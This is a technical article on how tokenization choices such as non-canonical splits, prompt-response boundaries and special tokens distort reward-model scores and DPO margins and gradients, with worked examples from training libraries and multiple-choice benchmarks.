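# Tokenization artifacts in reward modeling and direct preference optimization

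## Tokens, log-probability ratios and rewards

Preference training is a stage of language model development in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. An annotator marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model toward answers like the better one and away from answers like the other. Developers do this in two main ways. They can fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

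Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The same text can correspond to many token sequences. Annotators compare texts, but preference training optimizes quantities that depend on the token sequence. A tokenization artifact is a change in a score or a training update caused by how the text was split into tokens, when the text the annotator judged stays the same.

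### One text, many token sequences

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes it, the procedure splits a large body of text into bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token and adds it to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. To tokenize a new text, the encoder splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. This always produces the same token sequence for a given text, called its canonical tokenization.

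Tokens stay in the vocabulary after they are merged into longer ones, as Dong and Qin (2026) point out in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, so a word can usually be split into tokens in more than one way. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, give examples from the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The word "the" is token 1169, but it can also be encoded as "t" (83) and "he" (258), or as "th" (400) and "e" (68). The model receives only the numbers, so any connection it makes between 1169 and the pair 83, 258 comes from its training data.

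The canonical sequence need not be the shortest, or the one a person would choose. GPT-2's encoder splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although "Th" and "ing" are both in the vocabulary, and it splits "Thinging" into three tokens when two would be enough. The number of possible tokenizations grows quickly with the length of the text. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts 52 for the word "Tokens" under Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than 10²⁶⁷ for its own abstract.

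Encoding a text and decoding the result returns the original text, but decoding a token sequence and encoding the result may give different tokens. Vieira and colleagues call a token sequence canonical if this second round trip returns it unchanged. Non-canonical sequences occur in practice because a model generates one token at a time and gives every vocabulary entry some probability at each step. It can therefore emit "t" and then "he" even when the tokenizer encodes "the" as a single token. A training program that keeps only the text and encodes it again will then compute its loss on "the", a token the model never sampled. Dong and Qin have measured how this mismatch affects reinforcement-learning updates.

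Vocabularies also include special tokens that mark structure, such as the beginning of a sequence (BOS), its end (EOS) and the end of a speaker's turn. A chat template inserts these tokens as it turns a list of messages into one long string. In open-source software, the template is usually a short script stored with the tokenizer. Lambert (2026) prints several templates in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the one based on OpenAI's Chat Markup Language, every message has an opening marker, the name of a role and a closing marker. A new query ends just after the opening of the assistant's turn, and the model continues until it generates the closing marker. The template of the Tülu models puts an end marker after the assistant's turn but not after the user's. The same conversation therefore becomes a different sequence for each family of models, and readers of the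 conversation can't see the differences.

Training code usually masks the prompt tokens and computes the loss only on the response, so that the model is not trained to predict user questions. The objective therefore depends on the prompt-response boundary, which is the position in the token sequence where the scored part begins.

### Scores from comparisons

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Learning from such pairs takes an assumption about how judgments arise, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a hidden score r and sets the probability that an annotator picks y⁺ over y⁻ at

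P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. Only the difference counts. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing.

To train a reward model r, developers take a language model, add a linear layer that maps its hidden state to a single number, and minimize −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the pairs. In the common implementation, which Lambert prints in full, the layer uses the hidden state at the last non-padding token, often the EOS token. The score is therefore computed from one position, however long the response is, and the tokenizer and chat template determine which token is there.

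### The DPO loss as a sum over tokens

DPO does without the separate network. It starts from the goal that training with a reward model also pursues, which is to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, for moving away from a starting point. The model in training is the policy, πθ, with parameters θ. The frozen model that marks the starting point is the reference model, πref. This problem has a known solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and divides by a normalizer Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved that expression for the reward:

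r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / πref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the difference in the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ( β log[πθ(y⁺ | x) / πref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[πθ(y⁻ | x) / πref(y⁻ | x)] ).

Training averages L over the dataset. The constant β, a positive number such as 0.1, sets how much a departure from the reference model counts. The logarithm for each response in the formula is its log-ratio, and β times the log-ratio is its implicit reward. The margin, m, is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, so L = −log σ(m). Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, which covers a widely used open-source implementation, lists implicit rewards and margins among the logged values, so an artifact that shifts them also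 shifts the curves an engineer watches.

A language model gives a response the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For the i-th token of a response, define

aᵢ = log πθ(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log πref(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

The margin is then

m = β (Σ aᵢ⁺ − Σ aᵢ⁻),

with one sum over the tokens of the chosen response and one over those of the rejected response. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, derived DPO a second time from this token-level view, and *Se-DPO* (2026) treats β·aᵢ as a reward for the single token. A comma, an end marker and the word that settles the question all enter with the same coefficient β. Nothing divides by the number of tokens either, in contrast to methods such as SimPO that use the average log-probability as the reward.

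An example shows how an error affects the margin and loss. With β = 0.1, a chosen response with a log-ratio of +2 and a rejected response with a log-ratio of −1 give a margin of 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 and a loss of −log σ(0.3), about 0.554. Suppose a fault in the token sequence then adds a spurious +4 to one or both log-ratios.

| Case | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin m | Loss | Weight σ(−m) |
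|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No artifact | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| +4 on the chosen side | +6 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.332 |
| +4 on the rejected side | +2 | +3 | −0.1 | 0.744 | 0.525 |
| +4 on both sides | +6 | +3 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |

The last column comes from the gradient of the loss, the direction in which training moves the parameters:

∇L = −β σ(−m) ( Σ ∇log πθ(yᵢ⁺ | …) − Σ ∇log πθ(yᵢ⁻ | …) ).

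The factor σ(−m) is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and small when it ranks it correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that all tokens of both responses share this factor. An error at one token therefore rescales the update for every other token in the pair. The spurious +4 on the chosen side raises m, which reduces the pair's weight by 22 percent. The same error on the rejected side lowers m, which makes a correctly ranked pair look misranked and increases its weight by 23 percent.

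### Which errors cancel

If an artifact adds e⁺ to the log-ratio of the chosen response and e⁻ to that of the rejected one, the margin m becomes m + β(e⁺ − e⁻). The error cancels only if e⁺ = e⁻. Z(x) cancels from the loss in the same way, because it contributes equally to both rewards.

An error can also cancel one step earlier, inside a single log-ratio. If an odd tokenization lowers a response's log-probability by ten nats (units of the natural logarithm) under both the policy and the reference model, the subtraction removes the ten nats and the margin doesn't change. The error cancels to the extent that the tokenization affects both models equally, and the models become less alike as training proceeds.

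Rafailov and colleagues initialize the policy and the reference model from the same fine-tuned model where one is available, and Hugging Face's software uses the initial policy as the reference unless the user supplies another. When the two models start out identical, every aᵢ is zero before the first step, whatever the tokens are. Every margin is therefore zero and every loss is log 2, about 0.693, even if the pipeline is broken. The first logged values will not reveal an artifact unless the two models scored different token sequences, in which case the margins can start away from zero.

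The frozen reference model affects the gradient only through the factor σ(−m), which is one half at the start. The first gradient therefore has one term per scored token, taken from the policy alone, with coefficient β/2. A stray marker that the code counts as part of the response gets the same coefficient as a word of the answer, and it may well get a larger gradient. For a token with probability p, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit (the raw score behind the probability) is 1 − p, which is close to zero for a likely token and close to one for an unlikely one. Misplaced tokens tend to be unlikely. An artifact that is invisible in the first margin can therefore already shape the first update, and it can appear in the margins from the second step on.

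Some of these gradient terms cancel between the two responses. If both responses begin with the same tokens, the model predicts each token in that shared prefix from the same context. The log-probabilities and their gradients are then identical, and the subtraction removes them exactly, provided the computation is deterministic (with no random dropout). An error confined to the shared prefix therefore adds no terms of its own to the DPO gradient, but its tokens remain in the context of everything that follows.

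The rule holds for shared tokens, but shared text does not guarantee shared tokens. GPT-2's encoder turns "the" into the single token 1169 and "thx" into "th" and "x". Two responses that begin with these strings share their first two letters but no initial token, so nothing cancels. The prompt can cause a similar problem. In their token-level derivation, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues assume that both responses start from the same state, which they define as a sequence of tokens. If the two copies of the prompt end in different tokens, this assumption fails even though the prompt text is identical. Even when the prompt tokens are identical, the effects of a faulty prompt may not cancel. The prompt adds no terms of its own, but its faults change the context for every response token, which may change the two log-ratios by different amounts.

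After the first difference between two responses, identical tokens no longer cancel, because their contexts differ. In "Yes, of course" and "No, of course", for example, the tokens for "of course" follow different words, so their probabilities and gradients are similar but not equal. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyzes how this affects a DPO step. If the responses differ only in their last token, DPO makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, as intended. If they differ in one token in the middle and share everything after it, both are likely to become less probable.

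Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. A small step along g⁺ − g⁻ changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩, so the chosen response loses probability when ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². Shared tokens in similar contexts make this inner product large. The margin can still grow, as long as the rejected log-probability falls by more than the chosen one.

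Most of the overlap between real responses consists of very common tokens. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) tokenized Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data for the Qwen models and found that 69 token types, such as "the", commas and line breaks, account for 55.1 percent of all response tokens and 85.9 percent of the token mass that the two responses in a pair share. When they removed the terms of the most frequent types from the DPO margin but left the tokens in the context, the length-controlled win rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, rose from 49.7 to 52.8 percent. They also gave an existing reward model fragments made only of the frequent tokens, and its ranking agreed with the human labels 51.7 percent of the time, barely above chance. With only the remaining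 tokens, it agreed 61.4 percent of the time. The fragments are not natural text, so the absolute figures mean little, but the gap between them is consistent with the idea that a good part of the sum in a DPO margin has little to do with the preference.

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *TAB-PO*. They train models to extract information as JSON records, where the chosen and rejected outputs share nearly all brackets and field names and differ in only a few labels. They argue that DPO spreads its gradient over the shared tokens when it should go to the labels that differ.

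### The text and its tokenization as separate terms

For any sequence of tokens one can separate what belongs to the text from what belongs to its tokenization. Let t be a token sequence and s the string to which it decodes. Since t decodes to exactly one string, its probability is the probability of the string times the probability of this particular tokenization given the string, π(t) = π(s) · π(t | s). Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) use this factorization in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*. Writing it once for the policy and once for the reference model, dividing and taking logarithms gives

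log[πθ(t) / πref(t)] = log[πθ(s) / πref(s)] + log[πθ(t | s) / πref(t | s)].

All probabilities here depend on the prompt, which the notation leaves out. The left side is the log-ratio that DPO computes. The first term on the right compares the probabilities the two models give to the text, which is what the annotator judged. The second term is due to tokenization alone and is zero when both models give the sequence t the same share of the string's probability.

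For ordinary English that share is close to one under most models, so the term is small. Geh and colleagues found, however, that Google's Gemma model gives the canonical tokenization of " tongueless" a share of only 0.474, against 0.518 for the more natural " tongue" and "less". For "Hypnopaturist" the canonical share was 0.0004. If such a model is the reference and training doubles the canonical share of " tongueless" to 0.95 without changing the word's total probability, the log-ratio still rises by 0.70 and the implicit reward, at β = 0.1, by 0.07.

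The share under the policy cannot exceed one, so the term is at most −log πref(t | s), which is 0.75 for " tongueless" and 7.8 for "Hypnopaturist". At β = 0.1, the bound for "Hypnopaturist" allows a spurious reward of up to 0.78, more than twice the whole margin in the worked example.

The log of the canonical tokenization's share of a text's probability has no lower bound, which matters most for the rejected response. DPO can lower its loss by moving probability from the rejected response's canonical tokens to other tokenizations of the same text. The policy would then produce the rejected text as often as before, but tokenized differently, while the margin improved. This is an inference from the identity, not a measured effect. Ordinary likelihood training pushes the other way. Wolf and colleagues prove that, with a deterministic tokenizer, its loss contains a penalty that reaches zero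 only when the model puts all of each string's probability on the canonical sequence. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two responses' log-ratios and includes no such penalty.

The obvious remedy would be to score the string itself, by adding up the probabilities of all its tokenizations:

π(s) = Σ π(t), over every t that decodes to s.

*You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) argues that this sum is the more principled measure of a language model. The paper estimates it by importance sampling, which draws some tokenizations from a simpler distribution and reweights them. Geh and colleagues proved that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and that finding the single most probable tokenization is NP-hard. The usual practice is therefore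 to score only the canonical sequence and use its probability as the probability of the text.

How much this loses depends on the text. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated that the log-likelihood of the canonical sequence differs from that of the string by at most 0.5 percent in most cases, and by more where the data contain long, complex words. Even half a percent can matter, because a log-ratio is a small difference between two large numbers. For a response with a log-probability of −400, half a percent is 2 nats, as much as the chosen log-ratio in the worked example. In DPO the policy and the reference model each have such a gap, and the tokenization term is the difference between the two. The gaps are equal at the start of training, and measurements on single models cannot determine how far DPO drives them apart.

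A reward model's score has no such decomposition. The score is not a probability, so the scores of a text's different tokenizations need not sum to a particular total. The Bradley-Terry loss constrains the score only on the sequences in the training data, so two tokenizations of the same answer can receive any two scores.

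## Splitting the prompt from the response in DPO training code

Preference datasets usually store a prompt and its two responses as three strings. DPO needs two token sequences, the prompt with the chosen response and the prompt with the rejected response, and the position of the token where each response begins. Training code can encode the prompt and the response separately and join the tokens, or it can join the strings, encode the combined text and split the tokens. The two methods often produce the same tokens and the same split. When they don't, the terms in the DPO margin differ even though the text is the same.

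### Encoding the parts and encoding the whole

Let enc(s) be the canonical tokenization of a string s. For many strings a and b, enc(a + b) differs from enc(a) followed by enc(b), for two main reasons.

The first is a merge across the boundary. When the prompt and response are joined into one string, a byte-pair encoder can merge the last characters of the prompt and the first characters of the response into one token. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) gives two examples of single tokens from the vocabulary of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba: the Chinese phrase 是一个 ("is a") and the pair "):" that ends many lines of Python. If the prompt ends in 是 and the response starts with 一个, encoding the two separately cannot produce the token for the whole phrase.

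The second reason is that some tokenizers, including Llama 2's, add a space before any text they encode. The first word of a string then gets a different token than it would in the middle of a sentence. The table shows two cases with Llama 2's vocabulary.

| Text | How the code encodes it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "### Assistant:" | alone | 835, 4007, 22137, 29901 |
| "### Assistant:" | inside a conversation | 2277, 29937, 4007, 22137, 29901 |
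| BOS and the marker that opens a user's turn | separately, then joined | 1, 518, 25580, 29962 |
| BOS and the marker that opens a user's turn | as one string | 1, 29961, 25580, 29962 |

The "### Assistant:" example comes from Hugging Face's *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, the manual for an old version of a tool that trains on example answers rather than preference pairs. Alone, the three hash signs and the added space form token 835. After a line break, they become "##" (2277) and "#" (29937). The tool searched the conversation's tokens for the marker's tokens to find where the response starts. The marker encoded alone is 835, 4007, 22137, 29901, a sequence that does not occur in the conversation, so the search failed and the program stopped with an error. The manual's fix is to encode the marker with a line break in front and discard the first two tokens. *I blame the tokenizer* (2024)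 describes a similar trick that uses a globe emoji as the prefix. A search of the vocabulary for a prefix that never merges with a space turned up the emoji, which is a single token.

The other two rows come from *Tokenization Gotchas*, a guide that compares the fine-tuning framework Axolotl with Hugging Face's chat template. Axolotl encoded the pieces of the conversation separately and joined their tokens, while Hugging Face's template builds one string before encoding it. The sequences differ only in their second token, an opening bracket with a space before it (518) or without one (29961). Both tokens appear as the same bracket when decoded one at a time. A model fine-tuned on one sequence then receives the other in use, and nothing crashes. The guide adds that Axolotl had a good reason to work with tokens, since the mask that hides the prompt from the loss must also be set token by token.

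How often the two procedures disagree depends on the number of boundaries in a dataset and the text next to them. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Tokenization*, a user found that encoding a list of texts one by one produced 2,881 more tokens than encoding them as a single string.

### Encoding separately and joining

TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training, used the first design in 2025. Its DPO trainer tests from that year use the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response " blue" and the rejected response " green". The routine being tested encodes the three strings separately and appends an EOS token to each response. It returns 464, 6766, 318 for the prompt, 4171 and EOS for the chosen response, and 4077 and EOS for the rejected one. These token IDs come from a mock tokenizer with a fixed output for each string, so the tests check how the routine assembles the IDs and would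 pass whatever a real tokenizer did at the boundary between prompt and response. EasyDeL, another training library, has a routine with the same name and arguments.

In this example, the joined tokens are correct for GPT-2-style tokenizers because the response begins with the space. These tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so "The sky is blue." becomes "The", " sky", " is", " blue" and ".", with a token boundary where the prompt ends. TRL's current documentation also puts the space at the start of the response, as in " blue." and " green."

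If the space moves into the prompt, the strings become "The sky is " and "blue.", and the full text stays the same. Encoding them separately keeps the boundary where the dataset put it, but gives the tokens "The", " sky", " is", " ", "blue" and ".", with the space as its own token. This tokenization is non-canonical and appears rarely or never in the model's training data.

A dataset can also store only "The sky is blue." and "The sky is green.", without a separate prompt. Hugging Face accepts this format but recommends an explicit prompt. Code then has to infer where the prompt ends from the text the two entries share. Taking their longest common beginning would work poorly if the last words were "blue" and "black", because the prompt would become "The sky is bl".

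For conversations, TRL has split the prompt from the response as text before tokenizing. EasyDeL includes a copy of the code, which renders the prompt alone and then with the response, checks that the second string begins with the first, and takes the remaining characters as the response. The release notes for TRL 0.12.0, reproduced in NewReleases' *Major and breaking changes*, contain the same steps and announce a refactoring of DPO data processing. Counting characters places the boundary reliably, but encoding the two strings separately afterwards can still produce the wrong tokens. The current documentation states only that the trainer tokenizes each example with the model's tokenizer. Whether the trainer joins separately encoded strings or cuts a single encoded sequence depends on the installed version, and a user who needs to know has to inspect the tokens.

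### Encoding the whole and cutting

The chip maker Cerebras publishes DPO preprocessing code that uses the second design. Its central function, `build_tokenized_answer`, was written for tokenizers like Llama's, and its comments refer to a discussion among developers of a language-model evaluation tool that has the same problem. The function takes the prompt and the full text and proceeds as follows.

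1. It encodes the full text.
2. It encodes the prompt alone and counts the tokens, n.
3. It provisionally assigns the first n tokens of the full text to the prompt and the rest to the response.
4. It compares those first n tokens with the tokens of the prompt alone. If they differ anywhere, it moves the cut back by one token.
5. It returns both parts, taken from the encoding of the full text.

Between the third and fourth steps, the function checks that the two parts add up to the right length. That check can fail only if the prompt alone has more tokens than the full text, so it catches almost no errors.

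If the prompt is "The sky is " and the response is "blue.", the prompt alone has four tokens, the last of which is a single space. In the full text, the fourth token is " blue". Cutting after four tokens would therefore put " blue" in the prompt and leave only the full stop as the response. The fourth step detects the mismatch and moves the cut so that the response is " blue" and ".". Under this design, the model always receives the canonical tokenization, and only the position of the boundary can be wrong.

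The function fails when moving the cut back one token is not enough. Suppose the prompt alone gives tokens A, B and C, but in the full text B, C and the first letter of the response merge into D, so the tokens are A, D and E. The provisional cut falls after the third token, and the function moves it back to just after D. This leaves only E as the response, so the loss never covers the response's first letter. The correct cut would be after A.

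A more common problem is that the two responses of a pair can receive different cuts. The Llama 2 tokens in *Tokenization Gotchas* supply a realistic case. The marker that closes the user's turn ends in a bracket, token 29962, and a space separates it from the answer. If the prompt string includes that space, the encodings end like this:

| Encoded text | Tokens from the bracket on | Scored as response |
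|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 29962, 29871 | none |
| Prompt and "ipsum" | 29962, 23421 | 23421 |
| Prompt and "123" | 29962, 29871, 29896, 29906, 29941 | 29896, 29906, 29941 |

The space merges with "ipsum" but not with a digit. For "ipsum", the function moves the cut back and scores the space as part of the word. For "123", the prompt's tokens match, so the cut stays and the lone space (29871) remains in the prompt, unscored. But the choice between 29871 and 23421 determines whether the response starts with a number or that word, and DPO leaves this choice out of the sum for the response that begins with a digit. This follows from the code and the token numbers, but nobody appears to have measured how much it matters. It would affect pairs in which one answer opens with a digit and the other with a word, which must be common in arithmetic data.

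The Cerebras code checks that the two prompts match, allowing them to differ at no more than one token position and by no more than one token in length. The pair above passes. For larger differences, an older version raised an error with a message that the prompts "might only differ on the last token due to tokenizer merge ops". The newer version logs a warning and trains on the pair anyway.

Truncation can enlarge even a tolerated one-token difference between the two prompts. When a pair is too long, the code shortens the prompt first and then, if necessary, the responses. The original DPO code used the same order, according to a comment in PyTorch's torchtune library, and OptimalScale documents it for the LMFlow toolkit. Cerebras applies the length test to each prompt separately. If the chosen side's prompt is one token longer and sits exactly at the limit, the code by default cuts it to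 its last 512 tokens and leaves the other prompt whole. Training then compares answers to two very different prompts. Few pairs will hit the limit exactly, but the logs don't show when one does.

Torchtune avoids guessing the boundary by passing the entire list of messages to the tokenizer, which returns the tokens and a mask. Many tokenizers can also return which characters each token covers, so code can find the token that contains the first character of the response without encoding the prompt again.

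### What a misplaced boundary does to the margin

DPO code usually excludes the prompt from the loss with a mask. In one script on GitHub, every prompt position gets the label −100, and the code multiplies the log-probabilities at those positions by zero before summing. A misplaced boundary therefore includes a whole token's log-probability in the margin or leaves one out.

The following table uses invented log-ratios for the chosen response " blue." and the rejected response " green.", with β = 0.1. In the chosen response, the log-ratios are +1.5 for " blue", +0.2 for the full stop and +0.1 for EOS. In the rejected response, they are −1.0 for " green", +0.1 for the full stop and 0 for EOS. The prompt's last token, " is", has a log-ratio of +0.4.

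| Case | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct boundary | +1.8 | −0.9 | 0.27 |
| First word masked on both sides | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.02 |
| First word masked on the chosen side | +0.3 | −0.9 | 0.12 |
| " is" scored on both sides | +2.2 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| " is" scored on the chosen side | +2.2 | −0.9 | 0.31 |
| "blue" (+3.5) and "green" (−1.8) after a lone space | +3.8 | −1.7 | 0.55 |

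Masking the first word of both responses is the most harmful here, because the responses differ only in that word. The margin then comes only from the full stop and the end marker, which follow different words in the two responses. The gradient no longer contains a term that makes " blue" more likely or " green" less likely, so training on the pair teaches the model almost nothing about the color of the sky. Masking one token would matter less in a long response, unless the first word determines the answer, as "Yes" or "No" does.

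Scoring a prompt token as part of both the chosen and rejected responses doesn't change the DPO loss. The token has the same context in both sequences, so its contribution cancels, as it does for any shared prefix. The older Cerebras code relied on this, perhaps unintentionally. By default, it split the text just before the marker between the user's turn and the answer, so the marker counted as part of both responses. This shifts the logged rewards of both responses by the same amount and leaves the margin unchanged.

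This suggests that, for pairs with different cuts, code can encode both full texts, find the first position where their tokens differ, and start scoring there or earlier on both sides. For "ipsum" and "123", scoring would then begin right after the bracket in both sequences and include the lone space. Starting too late leaves out part of the comparison, but starting early doesn't change the DPO loss, because the loss depends on a difference of sums and the shared tokens cancel. This doesn't hold for methods that divide by the number of tokens, because the extra tokens change the divisor, or for training that adds an ordinary likelihood term on the chosen response.

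The last row of the table covers an unusual first token, the typical error when the prompt and response are encoded separately. A token's log-ratio can be at most −log πref. If the reference model gives " blue" a probability of 0.2, the limit is 1.6. If it gives "blue" after a lone space a probability of 0.001, the limit is 6.9, which can add as much as 0.69 to the margin at β = 0.1. DPO can therefore reduce its loss by teaching the model that words without a leading space may follow a lone space, a pattern that comes from the preprocessing code rather than from preferences.

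Whether the error cancels depends on the first tokens of the two responses. If the responses are "blue." and "blue-grey.", both begin with the token "blue", which cancels as part of the shared prefix, however unusual it is. If they are "blue." and "green.", the first tokens differ. Both are improbable after a lone space, so the errors may be similar in size, but they come from different predictions and don't cancel exactly. The worst case is when only one response would have merged with the prompt, because only that response then starts with an unusual token.

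All of this assumes that the policy and the reference model score the same tokens. Fireworks AI's service computes the reference scores once and stores them, so it warns users to keep the tokenizer and rendering consistent with those scores. If someone changes the preprocessing after the reference scores are stored, only one model scores the unusual token, and its effect no longer cancels even within a single log-ratio.

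### Prompts that end inside a token

Tokenization bias is a distortion that occurs when a prompt ends in the middle of what would have been a longer token. Qwen3's tokenizer merges the phrase 是一个 into a single token, so the training data hardly ever contains the token 是 followed by the token 一个. The model learns, correctly for its training data, that the characters after the token 是 are almost certainly not 一个. When a user's prompt ends in 是, the model therefore gives 一个 a very low probability, even though the user has not ruled it out.

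The goal is to compute the probability of the response r given that the text begins with the prompt x. Feeding enc(x) to the model imposes the stronger condition that the text begins with x and a token ends exactly where x ends. This excludes every continuation for which the encoder would have produced a token spanning that point.

Suppose that in some context the model gives the token 是一个 a probability of 0.06 and the token 是 a probability of 0.04, and that no other token begins with 是. Then 一个 should follow the character 是 in 60 percent of cases. But if the prompt ends with 是 and is encoded separately, the model gives 一个 a probability close to zero. The other continuations should share the remaining 40 percent but receive nearly all of the probability, so each is about 2.5 times as likely as it should be. The log-probability (natural log) of a response is therefore far too low if it starts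 with 一个, and about 0.9 too high if it starts with anything else.

The effect appears even when a model only has to repeat text. *Are you going to finish that?* gave Qwen3-4B this task and cut its answer off at natural word boundaries that were not token boundaries. The model did not continue 是 with 一个, the German " Ei" (egg) with "gelb" to form the word for egg yolk, or a closing parenthesis in code with a colon. The Chinese and code examples show that ending a prompt on a complete word or symbol is not enough to avoid the problem.

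These results concern generation by a finished model, so applying them to DPO is an inference. The policy and the reference model start with the same bias, so it cancels out of the first margin, but it still affects the first gradient, which tends to be largest for improbable tokens. If the chosen response begins with 一个, training starts by undoing the bias at this boundary. That could be useful if users' prompts end the same way. If they end in a template marker instead, part of the update corrects for a situation that won't occur.

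The standard fix is to remove the last token from the prompt and let the model choose again, limited to tokens that match the removed text. When scoring a known response, encoding the full text has the same effect, because 是一个 then appears as one token and the model can assign it the correct 0.06. The other response must be scored from the same starting point, or its sum will omit the 0.04 for 是. The `build_tokenized_answer` function encodes the full text but doesn't ensure that both responses start from the same point.

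### Moving one space in multiple-choice tests

The best measurements of a boundary effect on log-probabilities come from testing, not training. In multiple-choice tests, researchers often end the prompt with "Answer:" and check which of the letters A, B, C or D has the highest probability under the model. They can put the space after the colon in the prompt and score "D", or put it in the answer and score " D". Llama 3.1's tokenizer encodes these as different tokens, 35 and 423. Published studies and evaluation tools use both methods. *Mind the Gap* (2025) measured the difference for 15 open models on MMLU, a set of questions from 57 fields, and on five other datasets.

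Accuracy on MMLU was higher for all 15 models when the space belonged to the letter's token, and the difference was statistically significant for all but two. Some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Space in the prompt | Space in the letter's token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82 | 74.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B (not significant) | 71.17 | 71.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 |
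| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 |

Most of the gains were small, but they changed which model ranked first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led under one convention and Qwen 2.5 72B under the other. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points. The models' confidence also usually became more accurate. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 2.58 to 0.50 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but it grew for a few models, including Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

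Numbering the options instead of lettering them serves as a control. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 62.21 percent under both conventions, because its tokenizer never merges a space with a digit and so both produce the same tokens. The effect also shrank from 2.5 points to a statistically insignificant 0.5 when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, presumably because the reasoning had already determined the answer.

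In *Mind the Gap*, either every answer letter lost its space or every letter kept it, which corresponds in DPO to an error on both sides of a preference pair. If such an error lowered all log-probabilities by the same amount, the most probable letter would never change. Llama 3.1 8B must have changed its answer on at least 2.5 percent of the questions, so the error didn't cancel between the options. The study involved no preference training and no reference model. A DPO log-ratio would remove whatever part of the error the policy and the reference share, and the 2.5 points don't estimate what would remain.

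### Special tokens at the boundary

Chat formats remove most of these problems because they place special tokens between the speakers. Either the tokenizer isolates these tokens before merging the text around them, or the code inserts their IDs directly. According to Mistral AI's documentation, for example, its end marker never reaches the tokenizer as text. Merges therefore cannot cross a special token. If the prompt ends in one and the response follows immediately, encoding the two separately gives the same tokens as encoding them together, provided the tokenizer adds no space of its own.

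Not every marker is a special token. Llama 2's tokenizer splits the marker that opens a user's turn into three ordinary tokens, so it gives no protection against merging. Other templates place ordinary characters after the last special token. In the Qwen3 template, as printed in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a line break follows the name of the role, and two more follow the marker that closes an empty reasoning block. Line breaks merge with each other in many vocabularies, so a response that begins with one can still fuse with the end of the prompt. If the other response in the pair begins with a word, only one of the two is affected.

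Special tokens can also introduce errors. *Tokenization Gotchas* used the tokenizer of Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, a community fine-tune of a Mistral model, to encode "Ok", a line break and the marker that opens a turn. Encoding the text in two pieces and joining the results gave 6504, 13 and 32001, where 13 is the line break. Encoding it as one string gave only 6504 and 32001, probably because the tokenizer was set to strip whitespace next to the marker. If this happens in the prompt, both responses of a pair have the same faulty context and no additional terms enter the margin, but the model learns its preferences after a line break that may be absent in use.

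Comparing the strings would not reveal the fault, because they are identical. The guide recommends decoding the tokens just before they enter the model, which exposes the missing line break at once. Decoding is less useful for Axolotl's bracket, where the decoded text differs by only a single space. It cannot distinguish the separate tokens " " and "blue" from the single token " blue", because both decode to the same text. Those cases require comparing the token IDs. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes a related problem in reinforcement-learning code for agents, which arises whenever the code re-tokenizes a conversation after a tool call.

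## Re-encoding sampled text before training

Re-encoding happens when software saves only the text of a sampled response and the training program tokenizes that text again. This can change tokens anywhere in the response, whereas a misplaced prompt-response boundary affects only the tokens next to it. For example, a model that sampled "T" and then "he" can be trained on the single token "The", which it did not sample.

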